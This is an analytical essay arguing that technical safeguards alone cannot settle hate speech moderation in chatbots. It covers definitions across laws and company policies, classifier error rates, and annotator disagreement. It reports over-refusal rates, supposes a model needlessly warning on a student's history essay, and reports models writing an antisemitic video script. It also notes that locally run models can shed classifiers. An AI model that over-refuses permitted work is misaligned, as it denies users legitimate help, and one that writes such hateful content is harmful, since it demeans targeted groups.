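# Hate speech moderation in generative AI systems: why technical safeguards cannot settle it alone

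## How AI systems are kept from producing hate speech, and the argument that this is not enough

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models. These models learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of writing and then compose new text one small piece at a time. The collections contain plenty of abuse, which the models can imitate. Most large developers therefore forbid their systems to produce hate speech, meaning expression that attacks or demeans people because of a characteristic protected by law or policy, such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Legislators, companies and researchers have long disagreed about exactly where the boundary lies, but a chatbot still has to respond to requests.

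Developers enforce the ban with data filtering, refusal training, system prompts and classifiers. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) divide technical safeguards into internal ones, which training builds into the model, and external ones, which monitor or filter the text going into or coming out of it. Commercial chatbots usually apply both kinds to an ordinary request.

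### What happens to one request

The first safeguard against hate speech is applied when a developer assembles the training data, months before a user asks the chatbot for a joke about some ethnic group. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reduced harmful or sensitive content in the data for its GPT-5.6 model by using classifiers, which are models that score a text or image for belonging to a category such as hate speech. This filtering is imprecise because the internet does not divide neatly into good and bad parts, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact points out in *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*. Some bad material stays in and some good material is removed. Developers also would not want to remove every trace of hatred, since a model trained on data without slurs would struggle to recognise one.

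The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests or answer them only in part. Some of the training data comes from paid workers, who compare pairs of answers and try to provoke bad ones. A model trained this way might refuse to write the joke, or it might write something mild about the group's cooking.

The operator, meaning the company that runs the particular product, then adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A comedy app and a homework helper can run on the same model with different instructions about jokes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of clearly harmful test requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, with the site's system prompt in place, the figure was 99.53%,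 so the share of harmful responses fell more than tenfold with no change to the model. Over-refusal, which is declining a request that the developer's own policy allows, rose from 0% to 0.34%. These figures pool sixteen policy areas, so they do not show the effect on hate speech alone.

During a conversation, an input classifier scores the user's message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each designed to find one kind of violation. When one detects a likely violation, the company can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Checking everything with a large model costs too much, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that a slower reasoning model examines, according to its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

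After the model writes its joke, an output classifier checks it. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, most teams show the user the response while this check is still running, betting that most responses are fine. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that finish the check before the user sees anything.

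Afterwards the company may keep a record, and a person may look at it. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account of its enforcement work, describes human reviewers who audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. Users who repeatedly violate the rules can lose their accounts. But nobody reviews the joke while the user waits. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that human moderators play no part at the moment of generation.

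These safeguards all assume that a company is running the model. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave out the system prompt and the classifiers, leaving only the model's internal safeguards, if it ever had any. The remaining control is over distribution. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes how the model-sharing site Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from the far-right troll board 4chan.

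### Why a chatbot's answer is not like a post

Much of the thinking about these safeguards comes from social media, where moderation has mostly meant a choice that the *Technical primer* (2025) from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) calls "take down/leave up". That choice makes sense for a post because somebody wrote it, it sits on a server, and other people can see it and report it.

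Platforms' early classifiers looked at words and images, and users evaded them with misspelled slurs and coded language that kept changing. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes how safety teams then turned to behaviour, such as how quickly and in what pattern accounts reshared a post, which helped them avoid arguing over what the post meant. A private exchange between one user and one chatbot produces no resharing to measure. Companies can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but when judging a single joke they have little evidence besides the joke and the conversation around it.

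Another difference is that a social network carries messages between people, whereas a chatbot is itself the conversation partner, as *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) points out. If a chatbot writes a hateful joke, the company that made it cannot easily defend the joke as somebody else's opinion. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) considers what this difference means for rights. A chatbot's refusal limits the information users receive, but they can still type whatever they like and they lose no audience. Developers may have a claim of their own, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their content rules, and a developer's choice of what its chatbot will not write looks similar. Brown warns that this reasoning is very American, and that a guardrail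 might convey no message to the users who encounter it.

Users might not notice when safeguards have affected a model's output. The author of a deleted post can usually see that it is gone, but a user who receives a bland joke cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a classifier made it bland, or whether the model is just bad at writing jokes.

Chu and colleagues' experiments used tasks that are harmless in themselves, such as translation, summarization and story writing, with harmful text as the input. Much legitimate work also requires a system to read or write hateful words. A history teacher may need a Nazi pamphlet translated into English, a novelist may need convincing dialogue for a bigoted character, and a forum moderator may need comments sorted into hateful and acceptable. But someone who wants to distribute the pamphlet can make the same translation request as the teacher.

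### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is acceptable content that a system flags as hateful, and a false negative is hateful content that it lets through. The same system can produce both. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) reports informal tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 that began in September 2023. A quotation from a Malcolm X speech containing a racial slur triggered a content warning that did not mention the speaker or the history, but a line from a 1940s valentine that played on an anti-Chinese slur triggered no warning. The model and its filters are long out of date, but the two kinds of error are the same today.

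Precision is the share of flagged items that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful items that the system flags. If a chatbot writes 1,000 jokes, of which 50 are hateful, and its output classifier flags 40 of the hateful ones and 20 harmless ones, precision is 40 out of the 60 flagged, or 67%. Recall is 40 out of the 50 hateful jokes, or 80%.

If refusal training improves so that only 5 jokes in 1,000 are hateful, the same classifier catches 4 of the 5. It also still flags about 2% of the harmless jokes, or roughly 21. Only 4 of the 25 flagged jokes are hateful, so precision drops to 16%, although the classifier is as good as before. Where hateful content is rare, most of what even a decent classifier blocks can be acceptable.

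*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used real tweets to test what would happen if a platform moderated every tweet that an AI model flagged as hateful. In every language studied, full automation would have either removed large amounts of acceptable content or missed a substantial share of the hate. Precision was low even among the highest-scoring tweets. These figures are for tweets and do not carry over directly to chatbot answers.

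All of these calculations start from the number of hateful jokes, which was 50 in the example. The classifier did not supply that number; somebody had to decide which jokes were hateful.

### The argument in five premises

That dependence is the root of the case against leaving the matter to engineering. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. People, laws and companies draw the boundary of hate speech in different places, and no measurement shows which of them is right.
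2. A trained system takes its boundary from labels or rules that someone chose.
3. Some errors remain, and how to share them out is a value judgement.
4. Some of the facts that make words hateful are not in the text.
5. Written rules leave cases open.

Conclusion: technical safeguards carry out a decision that people must make and answer for.

If two groups of annotators (people who label examples as hateful or not) disagree about ethnic jokes, a classifier trained on either group's labels will reproduce that group's view, and adding more labels from the same group will only make it do so more faithfully. Much computational research assumes a single authoritative label for each item. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among moderators on the discussion site Reddit, cites work in linguistics and cultural theory according to which such disagreement is often inherent in the material.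 Companies still have to decide what to allow. The communication scholar Yphtach Lelkes says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that they have become "the de facto arbiters" of permissible speech online and lack any consistent standard.

Premise 3 would hold even if everyone agreed on where the boundary of hate speech lies. No formula determines how many harmless jokes are worth blocking to stop one hateful one. An engineer can write a number into the software, but it has to come from someone's view of which mistake is worse. It also matters whose harmless speech gets blocked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* recounts that audits of automated moderation on social platforms have found that speech by or about marginalised groups is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

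Premise 4 concerns information about the user. A joke about a group can be affectionate from a member and contemptuous from an outsider. Boicel criticizes automated moderation of reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use without hostile meaning) because the system has no information about whether the user is a member. The system could ask, but the user could lie.

Premise 5 is that people with the same text, facts and rules can still disagree about whether a rule applies, such as whether a ban on demeaning jokes covers a joke about thrifty Scots. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation has never been only a matter of applying written rules. It argues that moderation is also a way for a community to govern itself, and that moderators have traditionally settled edge cases by discussing them.

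The conclusion is compatible with safeguards that work very well, and it does not imply that people will decide wisely. The premises support the claim that people make the decision, but the claim that they must answer for it needs a further assumption, namely that whoever limits what others can read or write is accountable to them. Many readers will accept that assumption, but a developer who regards the chatbot's limits as the company's own expression might reply that it is accountable only to its customers.

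### The rival view

A sceptic can accept most of this and still think it hardly matters. On this view, nearly everyone agrees about the vast majority of cases, and better models will reduce the remaining disputes at the margins until they are insignificant.

Results from the last few years give the sceptic considerable support. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent had a perfect score of 1.000 for hate on its standard safety test. Such tests became so easy that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on harder conversations, modelled on cases that earlier models had handled badly. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. So the trade-off behind premise 3 is not fixed, because a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once.

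There are also reasons for optimism. According to *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a company that controls both how content is generated and how it is moderated can probably enforce its rules far more effectively than a social network can. In *Governing Babel*, Wihbey (2025) describes generative AI tools as the first whose grasp of language could match the scale of the problem on global platforms. A model that reasons about unsettled cases may even be able to resolve them. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk by Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, includes an account of a model's reasoning changing his mind about a moderation decision, though he also warned against treating such models as a panacea.

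*Speed-Running Content Moderation* adds that a platform can only leave a post up or take it down, whereas a chatbot asked for a joke can choose from a great many. A model with good judgement could pick one that no reasonable expert would object to, and so avoid the disputed cases. This is persuasive for jokes, but it helps much less with a novelist who wants an objectionable line. Someone also still has to decide which experts count as reasonable.

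OpenAI grades its models against its own policies, so a score of 1.000 means that the model produced nothing OpenAI forbids on those test items. This is real progress in reducing errors, but it is not evidence that anyone outside OpenAI would draw the boundary in the same place. A model can also get a perfect score on a test made up of clear cases while disputed cases remain as hard as before. *The Gray Area* was designed to address that concern and treats content on which moderators disagree as a separate, harder test for language models.

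Much therefore depends on how wide the margin is. The sceptic is right for practical purposes, whatever the logic of the five premises, if the margin contains only a few odd jokes and reclaimed slurs. But if it includes harsh criticism of a religion, or arguments about immigration and gender identity, it covers a good part of ordinary politics.

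## What counts as hate speech: laws, company rules and research definitions compared

How much ordinary political speech falls inside the disputed margin depends on which definition of hate speech is used. Definitions serve different purposes: criminal laws set whom a state may punish, company rules set what a product will write, and annotators use research definitions to label examples. Some differences between definitions reflect these purposes rather than disagreement about what is hateful, so not every difference in wording supports premise 1, that no measurement shows whose boundary is right.

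### What states punish

The closest thing to a worldwide rule is Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. It requires states to ban the promotion of hatred based on nationality, race or religion when this amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The words must incite other people, so merely insulting an ethnic group does not fall under it. The article does not cover hatred based on sex, disability or sexual orientation.

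In October 2012 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, brought experts together in Rabat, Morocco, to discuss how states should apply the article. They adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, printed in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), which proposes a six-part test. A statement has to satisfy every part before a court treats it as a crime:

1. Context: the social and political situation at the time made incitement likely.
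2. Speaker: the person had some standing with the audience.
3. Intent: the person meant to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
4. Content and form: the court looks at how direct and provocative the words were, and at their style and arguments.
5. Extent: the court looks at how public the statement was, how often the speaker repeated it and how many people it reached.
6. Likelihood, including imminence: there was a reasonable probability that the words would lead to action against the group, even if no action followed.

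The plan defines hatred as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation towards the target group", a definition taken from principles drafted by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. It also distinguishes between expression that is a crime, expression that justifies only a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and expression that deserves no penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility.

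The Rabat test is a poor fit for a chatbot's joke. The chatbot has no standing in society, its audience is one person, and it probably does not intend anything in the sense that courts mean. If the user posts the joke, the test applies to the user. A company that adopted the test as its product rule would have to allow almost anything in a private conversation, far more than the large developers allow. The test is the best-developed international standard, but it was built for prosecutors and gives developers little help with the requests that chatbots receive.

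European law goes further. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against a group, or one of its members, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. They must also punish anyone who publicly condones, denies or grossly trivialises genocide and certain other grave crimes, if the manner is likely to incite violence or hatred against such a group. Governments may loosen these duties considerably by restricting the offences to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting. They may also punish denial only where a court has already established the crime. According to the preamble, legal traditions differ so much that "full harmonisation of criminal laws is currently not possible".

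Germany has one of the stricter laws. Section 130 of its criminal code, reproduced in *Section 130 Incitement to hatred* (2018), covers people who incite hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or against "parts of the population", in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. It also covers those who attack the human dignity of such people by insulting them, maliciously holding them in contempt or defaming them, even without incitement. Both offences carry between three months and five years in prison. A further subsection punishes people who publicly approve of, deny or play down the genocide committed under Nazi rule, again in a manner suited to disturbing the peace. The code exempts denial and the distribution of hateful material for purposes such as teaching, research, art and news reporting, which would cover a history teacher's use of a Nazi pamphlet.

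The phrase "parts of the population" can include disabled people, employers, workers, political groups and certain occupations, according to the research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag. But prosecutors have read the reference to public peace as protecting only groups that live in Germany, and prosecutors in Kassel dropped at least one case on that ground.

Section 130 also keeps changing. The European Commission complained that it did not punish the denial of international crimes as broadly as the Framework Decision required, according to another paper from the Bundestag's researchers, and Germany added a new offence in late 2022. A classifier trained on German case law from 2021 would not reflect that change. In August 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, put forward a bill to make denying Israel's right to exist an offence under the same section, according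 to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). Rath (2026), in *Strafrechtsverschärfung*, reported in October that the federal government has a separate bill under which people sentenced to a year or more for incitement to hatred could lose the right to stand for election.

American law protects most of what section 130 forbids. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan officer who had made antisemitic and anti-black statements at a rally and talked of "revengeance". The Court's test, quoted in MTSU's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)*, allows the state to punish advocacy only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to do so. Threats and some other narrow categories of speech remain punishable, but hate speech is not one of them.

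The Court returned to the point in 2017. Simon Tam wanted to register the name of his Asian American band, The Slants, as a trademark, but the law barred marks that disparaged people. The Court struck down that bar by eight votes to none, as SCOTUSblog's *Matal v. Tam* records. Justice Alito's opinion in *Matal v. Tam* calls speech that demeans people for their race, religion, disability or similar traits "hateful", but holds that the constitution protects it. Only four justices joined that passage, but the other four agreed on the point in a separate opinion, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court unanimously reaffirms* explains.

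Alito's description of demeaning speech would fit in a European statute or a company's rules. The justices accepted the word "hateful" but disagree with German legislators over what a government may do about hateful speech. This disagreement still counts for premise 1, since the line between lawful and unlawful speech is a boundary too. But much of the gap between American and European law is of this kind, and it is less useful to a developer than it seems. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a company in San Francisco may forbid whatever speech it likes and cannot find its own boundary by reading American case law.

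### Wider definitions, and some neighbours

The UN has a second definition, written for its own staff. Its 2019 strategy on hate speech covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor". The definition does not require incitement, intent, publicity or likely harm. The strategy acknowledges that international law does not define hate speech and that people dispute what is hateful. Guidance for the strategy, quoted by the Carter Center, says that states may restrict some hate speech below the level of incitement if the restriction is set out in law, has a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. The UN's definition therefore includes a great deal of speech that the UN does not think states should ban.

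Researchers who build datasets have mostly used definitions of similar breadth. Thomas Davidson and colleagues, whose 2017 collection of labelled tweets became one of the standard datasets, counted language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, counts abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Annotators using Davidson's definition have to guess at the writer's intention, while HateCheck's definition requires a list of protected groups, and the test suite covers seven. Both definitions are reasonable, but a system that does well on one dataset is not necessarily detecting the same thing as a system that does well on the other.

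People also confuse hate speech with toxicity, offence, stereotypes and incitement. Toxicity, which many moderation tools measure, is rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Calling another driver a moron is toxic, but it is not hate speech because it does not target a protected characteristic. A courteous essay arguing that an ethnic group is born less intelligent is hate speech but not toxic, because it demeans the group without being rude. Offence is the audience's reaction, and a believer can take offence at a cartoon that attacks nobody. A stereotype is a generalisation about a group and may be flattering, such as the idea that Asian students are good at mathematics. It becomes hate speech when someone uses it to attack or demean. Incitement is an attempt to get others to do something. A speaker can incite a crowd without insulting anyone, for instance by announcing where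 refugees are staying and adding that somebody ought to deal with them.

### What the developers forbid

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi lists the February 2025 version's platform rules, which neither operators nor users can switch off. One is "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", and a separate rule forbids contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence.

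Anthropic addresses its *Usage Policy* to customers rather than the model. The current version, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, forbids using Claude to "incite, facilitate, or promote violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". It also forbids using Claude to engage in or promote discrimination on the basis of protected attributes, "including race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, or disability". Other clauses cover some of the same material by banning misleading information about groups or events, conspiratorial narratives meant to target a group, and use of the product to humiliate or harass individuals.

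Companies have changed the wording of their rules. One archived version of Anthropic's policy prohibited encouraging "hate speech", a term the current clause does not use. Another listed nationality where the current version has national origin, and its examples did not include caste. These edits are small, but a joke about holders of a particular passport is more clearly about nationality than about national origin. Meta made a much larger change to its social media rules in January 2025.

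Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI bans content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. In 2025, the acceptable use policy of xAI, which makes Grok, required users to obey the law and not harm others, but had no separate rule on hate speech.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google's defines "hateful" or "hate speech". That is reasonable in a document meant for customers, and leaving a broad term to be filled in later is a familiar legal technique. But training data, classifier guidelines and instructions to annotators then determine what counts as hateful in practice. Companies keep most of these private, though Meta's chatbot standards were leaked.

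### Six examples

The table applies the main definitions to six statements. The four legal columns show whether a private person who posted the statement on a public website would commit an offence or, for the treaty and the EU decision, whether states must make this an offence. The last two columns show whether the statement meets the UN's working definition and whether someone who had Claude write it would break Anthropic's rules. These are plain readings of the texts, and a court or company could reach a different result with more facts.

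| Statement | Article 20(2) and Rabat test | EU decision of 2008 | German section 130 | US law | UN working definition | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from a named country are lazy and dishonest | No | Unlikely | Only if it attacks human dignity | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A named religion's teachings are false and harm women | No | No | No | No | No, it is about a doctrine | No |
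| The Nazi genocide of the Jews never happened | Only if it incites | Yes, if likely to incite violence or hatred | Yes, if suited to disturbing the peace | No | Probably, as an implied attack on Jews | Yes, at least as misleading information |
| A historian quotes a slur from a 1930s pamphlet in order to condemn it | No | No | No | No | Unclear, since purpose is not mentioned | No |
| Members of a named political party are scum | No | No | Possibly, as "part of the population" | No | Unclear | Unclear |
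| A minority's recorded crime rate is above average (and the figure is correct) | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The generalisation about lazy foreigners is the most difficult case in the table for a chatbot because it is so ordinary. None of the laws clearly forbids it, the UN's definition plainly includes it, and a reader of Anthropic's policy could argue either way. It is also the sort of thing people ask for in jokes.

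The columns differ most on Holocaust denial. The disagreement cannot be about the facts, since the genocide is as well documented as any event in history. A German court and an American court could agree on every detail of a denier's post, including how hurtful it is, but only the German court could convict. Companies can avoid this disagreement by treating denial as a question of accuracy, as Anthropic's rule on misleading information allows. That approach does not work for the statement in the first row, which expresses contempt more than it makes a false claim.

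The apparent consensus in the row on religion is partly a result of which columns the table includes. Many countries have blasphemy laws, which punish insults to a religion and not just attacks on its followers. The Rabat experts asked states to repeal them because freedom of religion does not include a right to have a religion "free from criticism or ridicule". According to OHCHR's report, the experts also found that laws against incitement were inconsistent from country to country and sometimes excessively vague. They described a pervasive pattern in which serious incitement goes unprosecuted while authorities use the same laws to persecute minorities. A chatbot that followed local law everywhere would contribute to some of these abuses.

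Whether insulting a political party counts as hate speech depends on which characteristics a text protects. Most of these texts leave out political opinion, because people in a democracy need to be free to be rude about parties. Germany's broad phrase may cover it, and so might the UN's "other identity factor". The crime statistic on its own is not hate speech under any of the definitions. If the same accurate figure appeared in a leaflet calling for the minority's expulsion, the result would change in several columns.

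### Antisemitism: two definitions and one score

The dispute over how to define antisemitism has affected the testing of chatbots more visibly than any other dispute about definitions. In 2016 the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), a body of mostly European and American governments, adopted a working definition of antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". That sentence is vague, so the definition relies mostly on eleven examples. Some are uncontroversial, such as Holocaust denial or myths about Jews controlling the media. Others concern Israel, such as calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour, or applying double standards by demanding behaviour of Israel that nobody expects of other democracies. Under the definition, the examples could be antisemitic depending on the overall context, but criticism of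 Israel like that directed at any other country is not.

About two hundred scholars responded in 2021 with the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". Like the earlier definition, it treats it as antisemitic to apply the old myths about Jews to Israel, to hold Jews everywhere responsible for what Israel does, or to deny Jews in Israel the right to live there as equals. Under its fifteen guidelines, however, it is not antisemitic in itself to oppose Zionism as a form of nationalism, to criticize Israel's founding principles, or to criticize Israel in a way that some people regard as a double standard. The two definitions nearly contradict each other on double standards.

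Suppose two testers score chatbots on their responses to the same 100 statements, one following the IHRA definition of antisemitism and its examples, the other the Jerusalem Declaration. Both testers count 75 of the statements as antisemitic. The other 25 accuse Israel of being racist in its foundations, which the IHRA tester counts as antisemitic and the Jerusalem Declaration tester counts as political opinion. One model challenges all 100 statements as antisemitic. Another challenges the 75 and treats the 25 as political opinions. The IHRA tester gives the first model 100 and the second 75. The Jerusalem Declaration tester, who marks a model down for treating a political opinion as bigotry, gives the first 75 and the second 100. Both testers have applied their definitions correctly, and their scores differ because the definitions classify the 25 statements differently.

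The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation founded in 1913 to fight antisemitism. For its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers held more than 25,000 chats with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama between August and October 2025. They imitated ordinary users rather than people trying to break the safeguards, and used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Human and AI evaluators judged the responses. Claude scored highest with 80 out of 100, followed by ChatGPT with 57, and Grok came last with 21, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism*. All six models have since been superseded.

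The index covers 37 topics in three categories. "Anti-Jewish" covers the classic myths. "Anti-Zionist" covers what the ADL describes as antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism. "Extremist" covers narratives and conspiracy theories from extremist movements across the political spectrum, only some of them antisemitic. The models generally did best on the anti-Jewish category and worst on the extremist one.

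ADL, which supports the IHRA definition, has a serious argument for including the second category. People can repeat an old story about Jewish bankers by saying "Zionist bankers" and then deny that they meant Jews. A test that missed this substitution would be easy to pass and not very useful. ADL also argues that a connection to Israel is part of most Jews' identity, so hostility to all Zionists is in practice hostility to most Jews. ADL describes the category as covering antisemitism aimed at Zionism, which need not include every criticism of Israel.

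The Jerusalem Declaration argues that the IHRA's examples blur the line between hatred of Jews and legitimate political speech, and so discredit Palestinians who describe their own history and Jews who oppose Zionism. The declaration predates the index, but its objection applies to the index too. Kenneth Stern, who led the drafting of the text that the IHRA adopted, says he wrote it mainly to help people collect data on antisemitism, and he has objected for years to institutions that use it to police speech. A model trained to score well on a test built on the broader definition could learn to respond to a Palestinian student's essay on 1948 with a warning about prejudice.

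Dropping the disputed "anti-Zionist" category would not erase Claude's lead over Grok in ADL's results, assuming the three categories had equal weight. Claude's average over the other two would be at least 70, even if it had scored 100 in the dropped category, and Grok's would be at most 31.5, even if it had scored zero there. ChatGPT's average could be as high as 85.5, so the overall scores alone cannot show whether Claude would stay ahead of it. The choice of definition does not excuse Grok's overall score of 21, because Grok must have done badly on material that both camps call antisemitic. ADL found that some models readily wrote a YouTube script blaming economic collapses on Jewish-controlled central banks, a myth that the Jerusalem Declaration condemns as firmly as the IHRA does.

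ADL also counted a summary as a failure if it presented the arguments for a hateful theory without a warning or counterarguments, a scoring choice that has had less attention. The models did worst at summarising documents. A teenager who finds an antisemitic pamphlet online may need a warning, but a historian cataloguing four hundred of them wants to know what is in them. The historian and ADL can agree that the pamphlets are antisemitic and still disagree about what a good summary contains.

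### Is hate speech an essentially contested concept?

In 1956 the Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that some disputes over words do not come from confusion. He called concepts essentially contested if using them properly involves people in "endless disputes about their proper uses", which reasonable people sustain with evidence and reasons but no argument settles for good. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. Everyone who argues about democracy regards it as an achievement, but they rank its parts, such as majority rule, equality and participation in government, differently.

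Hate speech clearly meets several of Gallie's seven conditions. Calling something hate speech is a value judgment. The concept has parts that people can weigh differently: the target, the wording, the intention, the likely harm and the relative power of speaker and target. It can be revised when circumstances change, as the addition of caste to Anthropic's list suggests. People who disagree about the concept also know that others reject their usage, which is why the Jerusalem Declaration exists.

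"Hate speech" fits Gallie's other conditions less well. He had achievements in mind, whereas "hate speech" is a term of condemnation. He also required that everyone trace the concept back to an original example whose authority they accept. Nazi propaganda might serve, but American arguments about hate speech owe at least as much to slavery and segregation. His last condition was that competition between rival uses helps to sustain or develop the original achievement, and it is hard to say what this would mean for hate speech. The legal philosopher Alexander Brown offered another reading in 2017, arguing that the uses of "hate speech" resemble one another like members of a family, with no single feature common to all of them, not even hatred.

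If Brown is right, more precise words would end some disputes. A law against incitement and a company rule against demeaning jokes could both apply without contradicting each other, and the comparison of laws above includes several such cases. But more precise words would not have helped the scholars in Jerusalem, who understood what the IHRA's examples meant and thought some of them were wrong.

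Premise 1 depends only on the claim that no measurement settles these disputes now, which is weaker than Gallie's claim that they are endless. Parts of the disagreement are factual, though. Researchers can study whether laws against denial reduce violence, or whether a given phrase usually precedes attacks on a minority, and the Rabat test's likelihood requirement depends on such evidence. A strong enough result would change some minds, but not those of people who think adults should be free to read hateful material whatever its effects, or of people who think contempt wrongs its targets even when no violence follows.

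### The agreed core

These definitions agree more than a comparison of their differences suggests. If a man with a following tells an angry crowd outside a block of flats to burn out the immigrants inside, his speech falls under Article 20(2), the EU decision and section 130. American law doesn't protect it either, because he is trying to produce imminent violence and is likely to succeed. The UN's definition includes his speech, and every developer would forbid a chatbot to write it. More than 170 states have joined the covenant that contains Article 20(2), although the United States entered a reservation to protect its own rules on free speech.

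For chatbots, the agreed core is probably larger than the law suggests. US and German law differ on whether someone may publish a page of slurs calling an ethnic group subhuman, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to agree that their products should not write one on request, and probably few of their customers want them to. Developers can block such material without first agreeing on a full definition of hate speech. They can also measure how well their classifiers catch it, and premise 1 gives no reason to doubt the results. The objection also shows that the lack of an agreed definition does not make every boundary equally good.

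The statements about lazy foreigners and the scum in the named party, and a fair number of those about Israel, are still outside the core. Such statements may well be a small share of all requests, but they cluster around religion, immigration, nationality and war. A person who uses a chatbot mainly to argue about politics will therefore run into disputed cases far more often than an average over all conversations would suggest.

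People who agree on a principle also tend to agree less about how to apply it. Nearly everybody who condemns hate speech condemns language that treats a group as less than human. But when politicians and newspapers describe immigration as a flood, as they regularly do, some readers find it dehumanising because it likens people to a natural disaster, while others see a dead metaphor that journalists also use in phrases like "a flood of emails". Both groups could accept a developer's rule against "dehumanising language", but annotators would still have to decide whether the flood metaphor breaks it.

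## When the people who label the examples disagree

Before a classifier can learn from a comment about "a flood of migrants", someone has to label it. The developer usually writes guidelines, pays several annotators and asks each whether the comment is hateful. If three out of five say yes, the dataset records the comment as hateful and omits the two dissenting answers. Researchers call the recorded answer the "ground truth". Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match these answers as closely as possible.

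In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out that keeping all five answers would not change much by itself, because a classifier that gives one verdict per comment makes the fewest errors by siding with the largest group. Almost by construction, a classifier trained this way takes its boundary from labels or rules that someone chose (premise 2). But if annotators nearly always agreed, it would hardly matter which of them the developer hired.

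### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who answer at random will still agree on some texts, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two people label 100 texts. They agree that 20 are hateful and 60 are not, and they disagree on the other 20, with each person calling a different 10 hateful. Their observed agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80.

Each annotator said "hateful" 30 times. If they had scattered those answers at random, both would have said "hateful" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the texts and "not hateful" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

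κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists among the known paradoxes of agreement statistics. Suppose two annotators label 100 texts. They agree that 1 is hateful and 95 are harmless, and disagree on the other 4, with each calling 2 of them hateful. They agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.31. A low kappa on ordinary conversations, where hate is rare, is therefore weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it appears.

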